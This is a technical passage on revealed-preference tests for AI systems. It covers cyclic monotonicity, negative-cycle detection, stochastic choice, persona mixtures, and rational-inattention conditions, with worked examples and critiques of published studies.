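With language models, the order of the options needs as much care as the payments. If a tester runs each menu in only one order, a preference for the first position can look like a preference for the task in that position. Wang and colleagues found a large bias towards one position in several models, and corrected for it by randomising the order and estimating the bias. *Social Priors* ran every pair in both orders and read the choice from the probabilities of the letters labelling the two options.

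The model should also have to do the task it picks. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model writes its choice on the first line and then starts the task. To save money, they cut off long tasks after 300 tokens, a limit the model had no information about in advance. Running all 20 models cost about \$800. Nahum and colleagues stopped the output as soon as the model had chosen.

Running a separate session for each choice prevents earlier payments and tasks from affecting later choices. If the agent remembers earlier choices, the tester can tell it that it will carry out only one of them, drawn at random, as in experiments with people. If the agent's choices from the same menu still vary between runs, a test of the choice probabilities is more suitable than using only the most common choice, which discards information.

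### Building the graph and finding a cycle

Here is a record that is small enough to check by hand.

| Situation | A pays | B pays | C pays | The system picks | This implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | A | $U(A)-U(B)\ge 2$ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | B | $U(B)-U(C)\ge 1$ |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | C | $U(C)-U(A)\ge 2$ |

As in the earlier example with debugging, translating and summarising, every pair of situations passes but the full cycle fails. The three inequalities add up to $0\ge 5$, so no utility function satisfies them all.

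A program can find such cycles by building a graph with a node for each task and an arrow from each chosen task to every task the system turned down. The length of an arrow is the payment for the chosen task minus the payment for the other one. Situation 1 gives arrows from A to B, with length 3 − 5 = −2, and from A to C, with length 3. The other arrows with negative lengths run from B to C, with length −1, and from C to A, with length −2. A cycle violates cyclic monotonicity if its lengths add up to less than zero, and here the cycle from A to B to C and back to A has length −5.

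The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds negative cycles without listing them. It gives every task a starting value of 0 and goes through all the arrows in rounds. Whenever the value at the start of an arrow plus the arrow's length is less than the value at its end, the algorithm lowers the value at the end to that sum. With $n$ tasks and no negative cycle, the values stop changing within $n-1$ rounds and form a utility function that explains every choice. If a value still falls in round $n$, there is a negative cycle. In the example, taking the arrows in alphabetical order, the value of A falls to −5 in the first round, −10 in the second and −15 in the third. To find the cycle, the algorithm records which arrow last lowered each value and follows these arrows backwards.

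Each round goes through every arrow once, so the running time grows with $n^3$ if arrows connect all pairs of tasks. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm takes a similar time but finds the shortest path between every pair of tasks, allowing one more task as an intermediate stop at each stage. A negative path from a task back to itself is a violation. Cosaert and Demuynck note that Warshall's algorithm, a close relative, is a standard way to check GARP.

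The graph can also have one node per situation, with arrows between all of them. This works for bundles, which may never repeat exactly, but it is wasteful for a short list of tasks. With 5,000 choices among 20 tasks, the graph has about 25 million arrows, and Bellman–Ford may need about 125 billion steps. With one node per task, the program gets the same result by keeping only the shortest arrow from each task to each other task. The graph then has at most 380 arrows, and Bellman–Ford needs fewer than 8,000 steps.

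Software that checks only short cycles can pass a record that should fail. A program that compared only pairs of situations would pass the record above, and if there were a fourth task, checking triples as well would not be enough. Suppose four tasks are arranged in a circle and the system chooses each task once, in four situations. In each situation, the chosen task earns 3 points, the next task around the circle would earn 4, and the other two would earn nothing. No pair or triple of situations violates the condition, but switching every choice to the next task would raise the total from 12 points to 16.

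The Python library prefgraph has a setting for the maximum cycle length, which defaults to 3. In the current code, this setting affects only which violations the program lists. The verdict comes from Bellman–Ford and covers cycles of every length. According to a comment in the code, checking only short cycles could produce a false pass. With other software, it is worth checking which cycle lengths a reported pass covers. There is little reason to stop at triples, because the time needed to check them all grows with the cube of the number of situations, as it does for Bellman–Ford.

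The number of listed violations is a poor measure of how badly a record fails, because prefgraph lists each cycle of three once for every starting point. The single violation in the three-task example would appear three times. If a program accepts only positive prices, the tester can enter a constant minus each payment, such as 6 minus the points. The constant cancels because the system picks exactly one task in each situation.

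### Payments that do not rise in proportion

So far each task has been a separate option with its own payment. When a system chooses how much of something to do, the total payment may rise unevenly with the amount. An agent might pay 2 points each for its first ten searches and 1 point for every further one. Castillo and Freer extended the test to such cases. Let $m^t(x)$ be the money the agent would have in situation $t$ if it chose $x$. Choices fit a quasi-linear utility function exactly when, for every cycle of situations,

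$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[m^{t_k}(x^{t_k})-m^{t_k}(x^{t_{k+1}})\right]\ge 0 .$$

Each term is the money the agent had with its own choice minus what it would have had with the next choice in the cycle. These terms are the arrow lengths, so the same algorithms work. Castillo and Freer also express the test as a linear programme, which looks for a utility for each chosen option that satisfies all the comparisons. They recommend this form when the tester wants to allow for mistakes.

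Castillo and Freer's test does not require convex preferences, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. An agent that finds it hard to get started on a type of task might like doing none or ten but dislike doing five. Requiring a concave utility function would rule this agent out. To test for concavity as well, they replace each curved budget with a straight one that touches it at the chosen point, then apply cyclic monotonicity to the straight budgets. When the original budget curves outwards, the straight one includes everything the agent could have chosen and more, so this test is harder to pass.

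In their experiment, students entered figures from the 1876 Peruvian census into a grid. A task counted as complete only when the entries matched control sums based on the printed totals. The students did a practice task before choosing how many tasks to do. Pay ranged from \$3 for one task to about \$27 for ten and rose unevenly in between. The students chose seven tasks on average.

No student's choices all fitted even an ordinary utility function, except for the eleven students who never varied their choice. Castillo and Freer therefore calculated the largest share of each student's choices that fitted each hypothesis, and compared it with the shares for simulated students who chose at random. The average share was 77% for ordinary utility and 73% for quasi-linear utility, but only 63% when the quasi-linear utility also had to be concave.

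Of the 43 students whose choices fitted a quasi-linear utility by this standard, 19 failed once Castillo and Freer also required concavity. So a tester who uses uneven payments and adds concavity for convenience may reject many agents that have a fixed value of money. The same design would also work for an AI system that chooses how many items of a chore to do for different payments.

The stakes were below \$30. Castillo and Freer point out that, in studies of lottery wins and large subsidies, people change how much they work when they become richer, and suggest that quasi-linear utility may be reasonable only for small changes in income. With an AI system, too, it is safer to start with a narrow range of payments and repeat part of the test with larger ones before assuming that a point is worth the same at every payment size.

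## Testing choice probabilities when the agent is random

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so a test of single choices can fail an agent whose values never change. Suppose an agent values debugging and translating equally, and debugging earns 1 point more than translating in one situation and 1 point less in another. If the agent follows the softmax rule, applied to values in points with a temperature of 1, it picks the task that earns fewer points 27% of the time. It does so in both situations about 7% of the time, and that pair of choices violates cyclic monotonicity. Over hundreds of situations, at least one violation is almost certain.

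A tester can avoid this problem by applying the condition to choice probabilities. The theory assumes little about the source of the randomness. *Price Heterogeneity* (2022) mentions varying preferences, limited attention and deliberate randomisation as possible sources in people. In a language model, token sampling also adds randomness.

### Why choice probabilities are slopes

Let $v=(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ be the values of the options in a situation and $q(v)$ the list of probabilities with which the agent picks them. In a random utility model, the agent adds a random shock $\varepsilon_i$ to each value and picks the option with the highest total. On average, that total is

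$$W(v)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i\,(v_i+\varepsilon_i)\right].$$

The economist Daniel McFadden called $W$ the social surplus. It is convex because, for any given shocks, the maximum of several straight lines is bowl-shaped, and averaging over the shocks preserves that shape.

The slope of $W$ in the direction of option $i$ is $q_i$, the probability of choosing that option. If $v_i$ rises by a tiny amount, the highest total rises by the same amount when the agent was going to pick option $i$, and otherwise stays the same. $W$, the average of the highest total, therefore rises by $q_i$ times that amount. This result is called the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) states it for a wide range of shocks, including shocks that are correlated across options. The distribution of the shocks must not depend on the values.

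A convex function never falls below its tangent, so for any two situations

$$W(v_{m+1})\;\ge\;W(v_m)+q(v_m)\cdot(v_{m+1}-v_m).$$

Adding these inequalities round a cycle of $M$ situations, with $v_{M+1}=v_1$, cancels every $W$ and leaves

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} q(v_m)\cdot(v_m-v_{m+1})\;\ge\;0 .$$

This is cyclic monotonicity for choice probabilities. The test doesn't require knowing the distribution of the shocks, just as the earlier test didn't require knowing the utility function.

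The same inequality holds for a perturbed utility maximiser, an agent whose choice probabilities $q$ maximise $q\cdot v-C(q)$ for some convex penalty $C$. This is quasi-linear utility again, with the list of probabilities as the bundle, the values as payments and $-C$ as the bundle's utility. Softmax choice at temperature $T$ is the case $C(q)=T\sum_i q_i\log q_i$, which penalises the agent for concentrating probability on one option. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) notes that the probabilities are slopes of a convex function even when no random utility model fits them.

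Conversely, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) prove in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* that if the probabilities change continuously with the values and satisfy cyclic monotonicity, some convex penalty explains them all. Cyclic monotonicity is therefore an exact test of perturbed utility maximisation.

Another penalty measures how far the probabilities depart from a default list $q^0$. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that many post-training methods for language models trade off utility against this kind of penalty. With the usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the agent picks option $i$ with probability proportional to $q^0_i e^{v_i}$. A default that doubles the odds of debugging thus has the same effect as adding 0.69 points to the utility of debugging. As long as the default stays the same, it can't make the agent fail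 the test.

The probabilities also give little information about why an agent chooses randomly. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues consider an agent that always wants the best option but needs effort to learn which one that is. For suitable measures of that effort, it chooses with the same probabilities as an agent with random utility.

### An example with three options

With two options, cyclic monotonicity is ordinary monotonicity. Let $d$ be the value of the first option minus that of the second. For a cycle of two situations, the sum is the change in the first option's probability times the change in $d$, so the condition requires only that the agent never picks an option less often when its advantage grows. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, note that longer cycles add no further restrictions.

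Now take three tasks, A, B and C, that the agent values equally apart from payments. Task A pays 1 point in the first situation and task B pays 1 point in the second, so $v_1=(1,0,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1,0)$. Softmax choice at temperature 1 gives $q_1=(0.576,0.212,0.212)$ and $q_2=(0.212,0.576,0.212)$. The cycle sum is

$$(0.576-0.212)+(0.576-0.212)\approx 0.73,$$

so the agent passes. Suppose instead that $q_2=(0.65,0.20,0.15)$. Moving the point from A to B has made A more popular and B less popular, and the sum is

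$$(0.576-0.212)+(0.20-0.65)\approx -0.086,$$

a violation. As with single choices, a violation means that reassignment would yield a gain. The agent earns 0.776 points on average over the two situations together, but would have earned 0.862 if it had swapped its two lists of probabilities.

These numbers are exact if they come from the logits, but repeated runs give only estimates. With 100 runs per situation, the standard error of the sum in this example is about 0.11, so a result of −0.086 would be weak evidence of a violation. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.036, and the same result would be 2.4 standard errors below zero.

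For longer cycles, the program from the previous section needs one node per situation. The arrow from situation $m$ to situation $n$ has length $q(v_m)\cdot(v_m-v_n)$, and a cycle with negative total length is again a violation.

Random answers unrelated to the payments don't change the test result if the probabilities are known exactly. If an agent ignores the question 40% of the time and picks a task at random, every cycle sum shrinks by 40% but keeps its sign. An agent that always ignores the payments has cycle sums of zero and passes, as it can in a test of single choices.

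### Why the values cannot be logits

Using a model's logits as the values makes the test uninformative. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that softmax sampling is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as the values and the temperature as the scale of the shocks. Any logits will therefore pass, including those of an untrained network.

For example, if a model produced the failing probabilities above at temperature 1, its logits would be the logarithms of those probabilities, up to a constant. The model passes the test when those logits are used as the values, with a cycle sum of about 0.03, but fails when points are used, with a sum of −0.086.

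Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, found a similar problem in economists' models of games. If the shocks can have any distribution, the theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any single game. Testing the theory requires several situations and a restriction on what may differ between them.

The values must therefore depend on something the tester controls. The simplest assumption is that $v_i=a_i+m_i$, where $m_i$ is the payment for task $i$ and $a_i$ is the task's own value, which stays fixed. The unknown $a_i$ cancels when we subtract one situation's values from another's. The tester then needs only the payments and the choice probabilities, and it is possible for the agent's choices to fail the test.

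Cyclic monotonicity can also fail because the amount of randomness changed. Suppose one task is worth 1 point more than another and the tester samples at temperature 0.5. The agent picks the better task 88% of the time. If the advantage grows to 2 points but the temperature rises to 4, the share falls to 62%. This is a violation even though the agent's values are stable. Melo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the shocks have the same distribution in every situation. A tester can fix the temperature, but a model's answers may still vary more after a long or confusing prompt, so I would keep the prompts as similar as possible apart from the payments.

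### What full random utility requires

With three or more options, random utility is a stricter hypothesis than perturbed utility maximisation. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2015) shows that the two are equivalent when there are two options. With more, a random utility model also requires that improving one option never makes another more likely to be chosen. If A improves, the agent in any given run either keeps its original choice or switches to A, so it never switches from C to B.

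For example, suppose an agent picks each of three tasks, A, B and C, a third of the time. When A is worth an extra point, it picks A 50%, B 35% and C 15% of the time. These choices satisfy cyclic monotonicity because the agent picks A more often when A is worth more. But it also picks B more often, so no random utility model fits. A language model might behave this way if a higher reward for one coding task drew its attention to another coding task.

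When B improves, A loses some of its share. This loss must be smaller if C has already improved, because some of the runs that A would lose to B have already gone to C. In general, the mixed derivatives of $W$ with respect to different options must alternate in sign.

Changing which options are on the menu gives other restrictions. Suppose an agent picks A 70% of the time when the only alternative is B, and 70% of the time when the only alternative is C, but 30% of the time when all three are available. In a random utility model, A would have to rank above both B and C in 30% of runs, above B but not C in another 40%, and above C but not B in another 40%. These shares add up to 110%, which is impossible. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) compares two general tests of this kind. Jean-Claude Falmagne's test applies when there is data from every possible menu. McFadden and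 Marcel Richter's test also works when some menus are missing, but in general it involves infinitely many inequalities.

These tests can show that random shocks to fixed values don't explain an agent's choices. But passing them doesn't show that the agent has a single utility function, since a random utility model may also describe a population of agents with different utilities.

### Two personas that pass as one agent

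Suppose a model answers each prompt as either an "engineer" or an "editor", with equal probability. The engineer values debugging at 2 points, translating at 1 and summarising at 0, while the editor has the opposite values. Both follow the softmax rule at temperature 1.

| Extra payment | Engineer: debug / translate / summarise | Editor: debug / translate / summarise | Average: debug / translate / summarise |
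|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 24% / 9% | 9% / 24% / 67% | 38% / 24% / 38% |
| 1 point for debugging | 84% / 11% / 4% | 21% / 21% / 58% | 53% / 16% / 31% |
| 1 point for translating | 47% / 47% / 6% | 6% / 47% / 47% | 27% / 47% / 27% |

For the two situations with extra payments, the cycle sum is 0.73 for the engineer and 0.40 for the editor. For the model as a whole it is 0.57, the average of the two before rounding. The model's sum is always the average of the personas' sums, because a cycle sum multiplies probabilities by fixed numbers and adds the results. So if neither persona has a negative sum, the model can't have one either. Equivalently, each persona's probabilities are the slopes of a convex function, and the average probabilities are the slopes of the average of those functions, which is also convex.

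So a pass doesn't show that the model has a single utility function. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Identification With Additively Separable Heterogeneity*, show more generally that a varied population behaves on average like one representative agent, under an independence assumption. That agent's values can be misleading. A tester who fitted one softmax rule to the first row of the table would conclude that translating is worth 0.43 points less than either of the other tasks, even though neither persona ranks translating last.

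The result depends on the two personas appearing in the same proportions in every situation. Suppose that an extra point for debugging always made the model act as the editor, and an extra point for summarising always made it act as the engineer. The model would then pick the task with the extra point 21% of the time in both situations, and the cycle sum would be −0.73. The model would fail the test even though each persona has stable values.

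Models that reason before answering can raise the same difficulty. A model's overall probability of choosing debugging is an average over all the reasoning it might write, and it may favour different values depending on that reasoning. Payments can change what reasoning the model writes, so this average need not satisfy the condition.

Repeated choices within one context can help distinguish a mixture from a single noisy agent. Suppose a persona lasts for a whole conversation. With no extra payments, a single agent with the average probabilities and independent choices would pick debugging twice in a row 14% of the time. The mixture would do so 23% of the time, because if the engineer makes the first choice, the engineer also makes the second.

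A language model may also repeat itself because it can see its earlier answer. To avoid this, a tester can save a conversation just before the choice and sample the next answer many times from that point. If earlier text has determined the persona, the model will choose debugging in near 67% of samples in some conversations and near 9% in others, whereas a single agent would choose it in near 38% of samples in every conversation.

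The tester should also calculate the probabilities separately for each system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and each wording of the question. If the prompts imply different values, the pooled probabilities describe a mixture of those values. If the model writes out its reasoning, the tester should also compare the probabilities across different pieces of reasoning.

If these comparisons find no differences, choice data may not be enough to tell whether the network has one set of values or several. At a single token the network produces one list of probabilities, which could have come from either. Fosgerau and Rehbeck find a similar limit for agents whose value for an option depends on what else is on the menu. Such agents can have non-transitive preferences and still choose with exactly the same probabilities as a perturbed utility maximiser with fixed values.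 Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using decision times or brain imaging to tell the two kinds of agent apart. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be the network's internal activations.

### A test on laboratory games

Melo and colleagues used cyclic monotonicity to test quantal response equilibrium, a theory in which players of a game make random errors but correctly anticipate how often others choose each action. They had 96 students play card-matching games with three cards. The four games differed only in the payoffs of one player, the row player. In one game, that player earned 55 units instead of 30 when both players chose the joker.

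The students played in three sessions, each covering two or four of the games, with 10 or 20 rounds per game. The experimenters paired them with new opponents each round and paid them 90 cents per 100 units, plus a \$7 show-up fee. The value of each card was its expected payoff, which depends on how often the opposing player chooses each card. The students played both roles, and for the individual results in the table below, Melo and colleagues estimated the opponent's choices from the student's own play in the opposite role.

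Four games form 20 different cycles, and with two player roles there are 40 inequalities. Some estimated sums will be negative by chance, so the test has to take sampling error into account. Let $\hat\mu_\ell$ be the estimated cycle sum in inequality $\ell$, with the sign chosen so that negative values are violations, and let $\hat\sigma_\ell$ be its standard error. The test statistic is

$$S=\sum_{\ell=1}^{40}\left(\min\{\hat\mu_\ell/\hat\sigma_\ell,\,0\}\right)^2 ,$$

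so satisfied inequalities contribute nothing and large, precisely measured violations contribute most. To find out how large $S$ could be by chance, Melo and colleagues simulated it with a method that gives little weight to inequalities the data satisfy comfortably. Including these at full weight would raise the threshold and make violations harder to detect.

| Data | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|
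| All students pooled | Rejected: statistic 68.2, threshold 30.0 |
| Row players pooled | Rejected: statistic 68.2, threshold 26.3 |
| Column players pooled | Not rejected: statistic 0, threshold 6.8 |
| Each student separately | Rejected for 29 of 96 |

Melo and colleagues attribute the pooled rejection partly to differences between students. But the argument about mixtures shows that such differences can't cause a failure if the same students play every game and value the payoffs in the same way. In this experiment, different sessions covered different games, so the mix of students changed from game to game. This change could produce a violation, and so could students whose own choices were inconsistent. An auditor who tests an AI system should therefore use the same mix of prompts and model versions in every situation.

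The individual results depend partly on how the opponent's choices are estimated. Melo and colleagues rejected the theory for 7 students as row players and 16 as column players when they used the choices of each student's actual opponents, and for 20 and 18 when they used the student's own play. The results are weak evidence that the other 67 students were consistent. A student's estimated probabilities violated 42% of the inequalities on average, but the students played so few rounds that most students' violations could have been due to chance. In simulations, the test always rejected behaviour that violated every inequality, but the smallest simulated sample had 250 rounds per game, far more than any student played.

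In a follow-up paper, *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) no longer assumed that utility equals the payoff. They estimated both the utility function and the distribution of errors for a simpler matching game. With these flexible assumptions, they rejected quantal response for 30% of participants, compared with 70% under the conventional ones. In their simulations, a test meant to reject consistent players 5% of the time sometimes rejected them more than 90% of the time when its assumptions were wrong. They also strongly rejected the softmax form. Participants made more very small and very large errors than it predicts, and tended to pick the action at the top of the screen by mistake.

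The test by Melo and colleagues doesn't assume softmax, so the exact shape of the error distribution wouldn't bias it. But the tester must know how payoffs translate into value, which for an AI system again means assuming that a point is always worth the same.

### Estimating how much each feature matters

The tester may not know how an option's features combine into its value. For example, an option might offer points but require a chore, and the tester may want to know how many points make up for each item of the chore. *Estimating Semi-parametric Panel Multinomial Choice Models using Cyclic Monotonicity* (Shi, Shum and Song, 2016) uses the inequalities to estimate such weights without assuming a distribution for the shocks.

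In their model, the value of option $k$ to agent $i$ in situation $t$ is $A_i^k+\beta\cdot X_{it}^k$. The list $X_{it}^k$ holds the option's features, $\beta$ holds their weights, and $A_i^k$ is a fixed value that may differ between agents. With at least two situations per agent, the fixed values cancel. For any pair of situations $s$ and $t$, the true weights must satisfy

$$\sum_k \left(\beta\cdot X_{is}^k-\beta\cdot X_{it}^k\right)\left(q_{is}^k-q_{it}^k\right)\ge 0 ,$$

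where $q_{is}^k$ is the probability of choosing option $k$. For each pair of situations, the estimator averages the size of the violations across agents. It then picks the weights for which the largest of these averages is as small as possible, a problem that standard convex optimisation can solve.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change whether they satisfy the inequalities, so Shi and colleagues scale them until their squares add up to 1. If points had a weight of 0.8 and chore items −0.6, one more chore item would cancel out 0.75 points. How precisely the data determine the weights depends on how much the features vary. If they vary too little, a range of weights satisfies every inequality.

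In simulations with three options and two situations per agent, one weight had a true value of about 0.45 after scaling. The typical error in its estimate fell from 0.16 with 250 agents to 0.06 with 2,000. Shi and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true weights as the number of agents grows, but they do not prove how fast.

They also applied the method to sales of toilet paper at 54 supermarkets. In a ten-week sample, higher prices reduced a brand's share, as expected, with a weight of −0.97. The estimates suggested that shoppers were more sensitive to price when a brand was on sale, but the size of this effect is uncertain because its weight was −0.21 with ten weeks of data and −0.10 with fifteen.

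In a test of a language model, each system prompt could be treated as an agent. The engineer and the editor could then have different fixed values for debugging, as long as they gave points and chores the same relative weight. The estimator returns the best-fitting weights even when no weights satisfy all the inequalities, so the tester should also compare the size of the remaining violations with sampling error.

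## Testing when the agent's beliefs are unknown

When the outcome of an option is uncertain, its value to an agent depends on what the agent believes as well as what it wants. Suppose an AI agent reviews changes to a program. Approving a change that works earns it 10 points, approving a broken one loses it $L$ points, and rejecting a change earns 0. The agent approves a change that has a 30% chance of being broken. If it knows the risk, $L$ can be at most about 23. If it puts the risk at 15%, $L$ can be as high as about 57. A tester who assumes that the agent knows the risk could conclude that it cares little about bugs when it has only underestimated the risk. Caplin (2016) notes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data conflate utilities with perceptions in this way.

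An agent with stable values can also fail a test because the tester doesn't know its beliefs. If it rejects one change despite a bonus for approving it, but approves another without a bonus, the agent may have thought the first was riskier.

The simplest remedy is to keep the evidence the same. If the tester shows the agent one change many times and varies only a sure payment for approving it, the expected utility of approval before the payment stays fixed. This term cancels in the sum around every cycle, so the tests described so far still work. But the value recovered for "approve" depends on both $L$ and the agent's belief about that change. To separate them, the tester needs either the truth about each case or the agent's statement of its beliefs.

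### Recording the truth alongside the choice

Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, work with data that record the true state of the world next to each choice. Let $P(a,\omega)$ be the share of cases in which the state is $\omega$ and the agent takes action $a$. The tester sees these shares but not what the agent noticed in each case. Under a condition called No Improving Action Switches (NIAS), for every action $a$ that the agent takes and every alternative $b$,

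$$\sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u(a,\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u(b,\omega).$$

The condition requires that the agent could not have done better by replacing $a$ with $b$ every time it chose $a$, a switch that needs no extra information. It doesn't cover more selective switches, such as rejecting only some of the changes the agent approved, because those might have required information it lacked.

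Suppose the reviewer sees 100 changes, of which 70 work.

| | Working | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 50 | 15 |
| Rejects | 20 | 15 |

Its approvals are worth $500-15L$ points in total, and rejecting those changes would have been worth nothing, so $L$ is at most 33. Approving the changes it rejected would have been worth $200-15L$, so $L$ is at least 13. Any value in between fits the record. The tester can find this range without knowing what the agent noticed about any particular change.

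NIAS allows for hidden information but not for mistaken beliefs. It is an exact test of whether the agent starts from the true frequencies, updates them correctly on what it notices and maximises expected utility. If the reviewer loses 50 points for approving a broken change but underestimates how many of its approvals are broken, the tester will wrongly conclude that $L$ is at most 33.

### When the agent decides how closely to look

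An agent may also choose how much information to gather, for instance by running more tests on a change. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean characterised agents that choose their information to maximise expected utility minus a cost. The cost can take any form, as long as it depends on the information and not on what is at stake. Write

$$V_i(P_j)=\sum_a \max_b \sum_\omega P_j(a,\omega)\,u_i(b,\omega)$$

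for the most that an agent could expect to earn in situation $i$ if it used the information revealed by its choices in situation $j$. If $K_i$ is the cost of the information it chose in situation $i$, then

$$V_i(P_i)-K_i\;\ge\;V_i(P_j)-K_j .$$

Adding these inequalities round a cycle cancels the costs and leaves

$$\sum_i V_i(P_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i V_i(P_{i+1}).$$

This is No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC), which some papers call No Improving Action Cycles. It is cyclic monotonicity with information as the bundle and the cost of information as a negative utility. The inequality remains valid even if the agent knew more than its actions reveal, because the extra knowledge didn't raise its payoff in the situation where it chose those actions and could only have raised its payoff in others. NIAS and NIAC together hold exactly when some cost of information explains the record.

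Caplin and colleagues illustrate both conditions with an experiment by Dean and Neligh, in which people guessed whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. A correct guess earned "probability points", each worth a 1% chance of a cash prize.

| Points for a correct guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 95 | 75% |

NIAS holds because both guesses were right more often than wrong. Checking NIAC for the first two rows means swapping the information people used in the two problems. With the information from the 40-point problem, people would have earned about 0.2 points more in the 5-point problem, but with the information from the 5-point problem, they would have earned 1.6 points fewer in the 40-point problem. The swap loses points overall, so NIAC holds. In a symmetric task like this, NIAC requires only that accuracy never falls as the reward rises.

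If people had a fixed capacity and could look in any feasible way without extra effort, even the gain of 0.2 would be a violation. Caplin and colleagues call this stricter condition No Improving Switches (NIS), and the ball data clearly violate it. People evidently looked more carefully when more was at stake.

NIAC can also fail when the tester knows the payoffs. In an experiment where people identified the most common shape on a screen for six different rewards, the pooled choices violated NIAC at all four levels of difficulty. They also violated it in a task about judging angles, where rewards barely affected accuracy, so a small drop by chance was enough to cause a violation. These results are raw estimates that don't account for sampling error.

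### A classifier with a known objective

For a machine learning system, the developer sets the loss function, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, treated the negative of this loss as a known utility. They trained CheXNeXt, a neural network that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia, on 112,120 images, about 1.3% of them labelled as pneumonia. The loss gave weight $\beta$ to errors on pneumonia cases and $1-\beta$ to errors on the rest, and they set $\beta$ to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. They averaged the predictions from many training runs to reduce random variation.

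If the chance of pneumonia is $r$, the score that minimises expected loss is

$$s=\frac{\beta r}{\beta r+(1-\beta)(1-r)} .$$

With $\beta=0.99$, an X-ray with a 1.3% chance of pneumonia should therefore get a score of about 57%. Anyone who took that score for the network's belief would think the network greatly overestimated the risk. The actual scores followed the formula closely, so the network passed NIAS.

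It failed the stricter NIS condition, because training with a lower weight on pneumonia always produced lower losses, even when the losses were calculated with the higher weight. It passed NIAC, so some cost of learning can explain why training did not find the better solution. Caplin, Martin and Marx call this a pseudo-cost, since it need not correspond to any real use of computing power.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier has to learn to tell cases apart as well as choose how to label them, and that changing the loss to correct its choices can weaken its incentive to learn. A tester who changes the payoffs may likewise change both what a system finds out and how it uses the information.

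### What a pass proves when the utilities are free

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied the same conditions, NIAS and NIAC, without assuming a known utility. They trained networks of five designs to sort small pictures into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For each design and each of three training schedules, they compared 20 networks trained for between 10 and 200 passes through the data. They recorded the average probability each network gave to each label for pictures of each true class. They then used a program to search for utility functions and information costs, one of each per network, that together satisfied both conditions.

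It found them in every case, with room to spare. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy conclude that the networks behave like utility maximisers that pay for information. However, if each network may have its own utility function, no record can fail. Let $r_k(x|a)$ be the share of the pictures that network $k$ labels $a$ whose true class is $x$, and set

$$u_k(x,a)=2\,r_k(x|a)-\sum_y r_k(y|a)^2 .$$

This is a standard rule for scoring forecasts, under which the best report is the true distribution. Network $k$ therefore does best by keeping its own labels, and NIAS holds. Now set the cost of each network's information equal to the utility that network gets from it. Another network would get at most that much utility from the same information, so switching to it would bring no net gain, and NIAC holds as well. (Adding a constant and rescaling keeps the utilities within the range that the program allows.)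 A network that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat also passes. To pass by a clear margin, the networks need little more than labels that carry different information and errors that differ between networks.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also ran a version in which all 20 networks share one utility function but each has its own sensitivity to cost. All the designs passed this too, with an average margin about a twentieth as large. The test is still easy, because any set of networks whose labels are usually correct will pass. The tester can set the shared utility to 1 for a correct label and almost 0 for a wrong one, let the cost of information rise more and more steeply with accuracy, and make the more accurate networks less sensitive to that cost. Each network's accuracy is then the best trade-off for that network.

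The recovered utilities are also unstable. From the identified set, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy picked the utility function with the fewest large entries. For a network design called VGG16, this function gave 171 to classifying trucks correctly and 1.4 to classifying ships correctly, which they read as a priority about 100 times higher for trucks. When the training schedule halved the step size every 30 passes through the training data instead of every 20, trucks got 12 and ships got 146. Such a small change seems unlikely to have reversed the network's priorities, so many utility functions probably fit about equally well and the choice between them was close to arbitrary.

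They do report that, after fitting utilities to networks trained on pictures with various amounts of added noise, they predicted accuracy at the noise levels in between to within 5.9 percentage points. But these levels lay halfway between closely spaced ones, so averaging the neighbouring accuracies, which requires no utility function, would be a natural benchmark.

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) applied the method to language models in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*. An agent built on a LLaMA model sorted texts into six levels of hate speech, which gave 200 pairs of true and predicted levels. They chose the utility function that satisfied NIAS and NIAC by the largest margin. Utility was higher when the predicted level was close to the true one, and highest for correctly identifying the most toxic texts.

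Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that trivial utilities can satisfy the conditions, so they maximise the margin, which excludes a constant utility. The scoring-rule argument still applies, however, because each environment in their test may have its own utility function. The data are also sparse, averaging fewer than six observations for each of the 36 combinations of levels. The high value for the most toxic texts may mean that the agent prioritises them, or only that they are the easiest to recognise.

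A tester can make the conditions informative again by requiring the same unknown utility in every situation and adding known payments $m_i(a,\omega)$. Keeping the same actions is always one of the possibilities in $V_i(P_{i+1})$, so NIAS and NIAC together imply

$$\sum_i\sum_{a,\omega} m_i(a,\omega)\left[P_i(a,\omega)-P_{i+1}(a,\omega)\right]\;\ge\;0 .$$

The unknown utility cancels, as it did in the earlier tests. For example, if the code reviewer earns 5 extra points in one situation for every broken change it rejects, it must reject at least as many broken changes there as it does without the bonus, given the same mix of changes. The reviewer's choices can violate this inequality. The test still assumes that a point has the same value in every situation.

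### Asking for the beliefs separately

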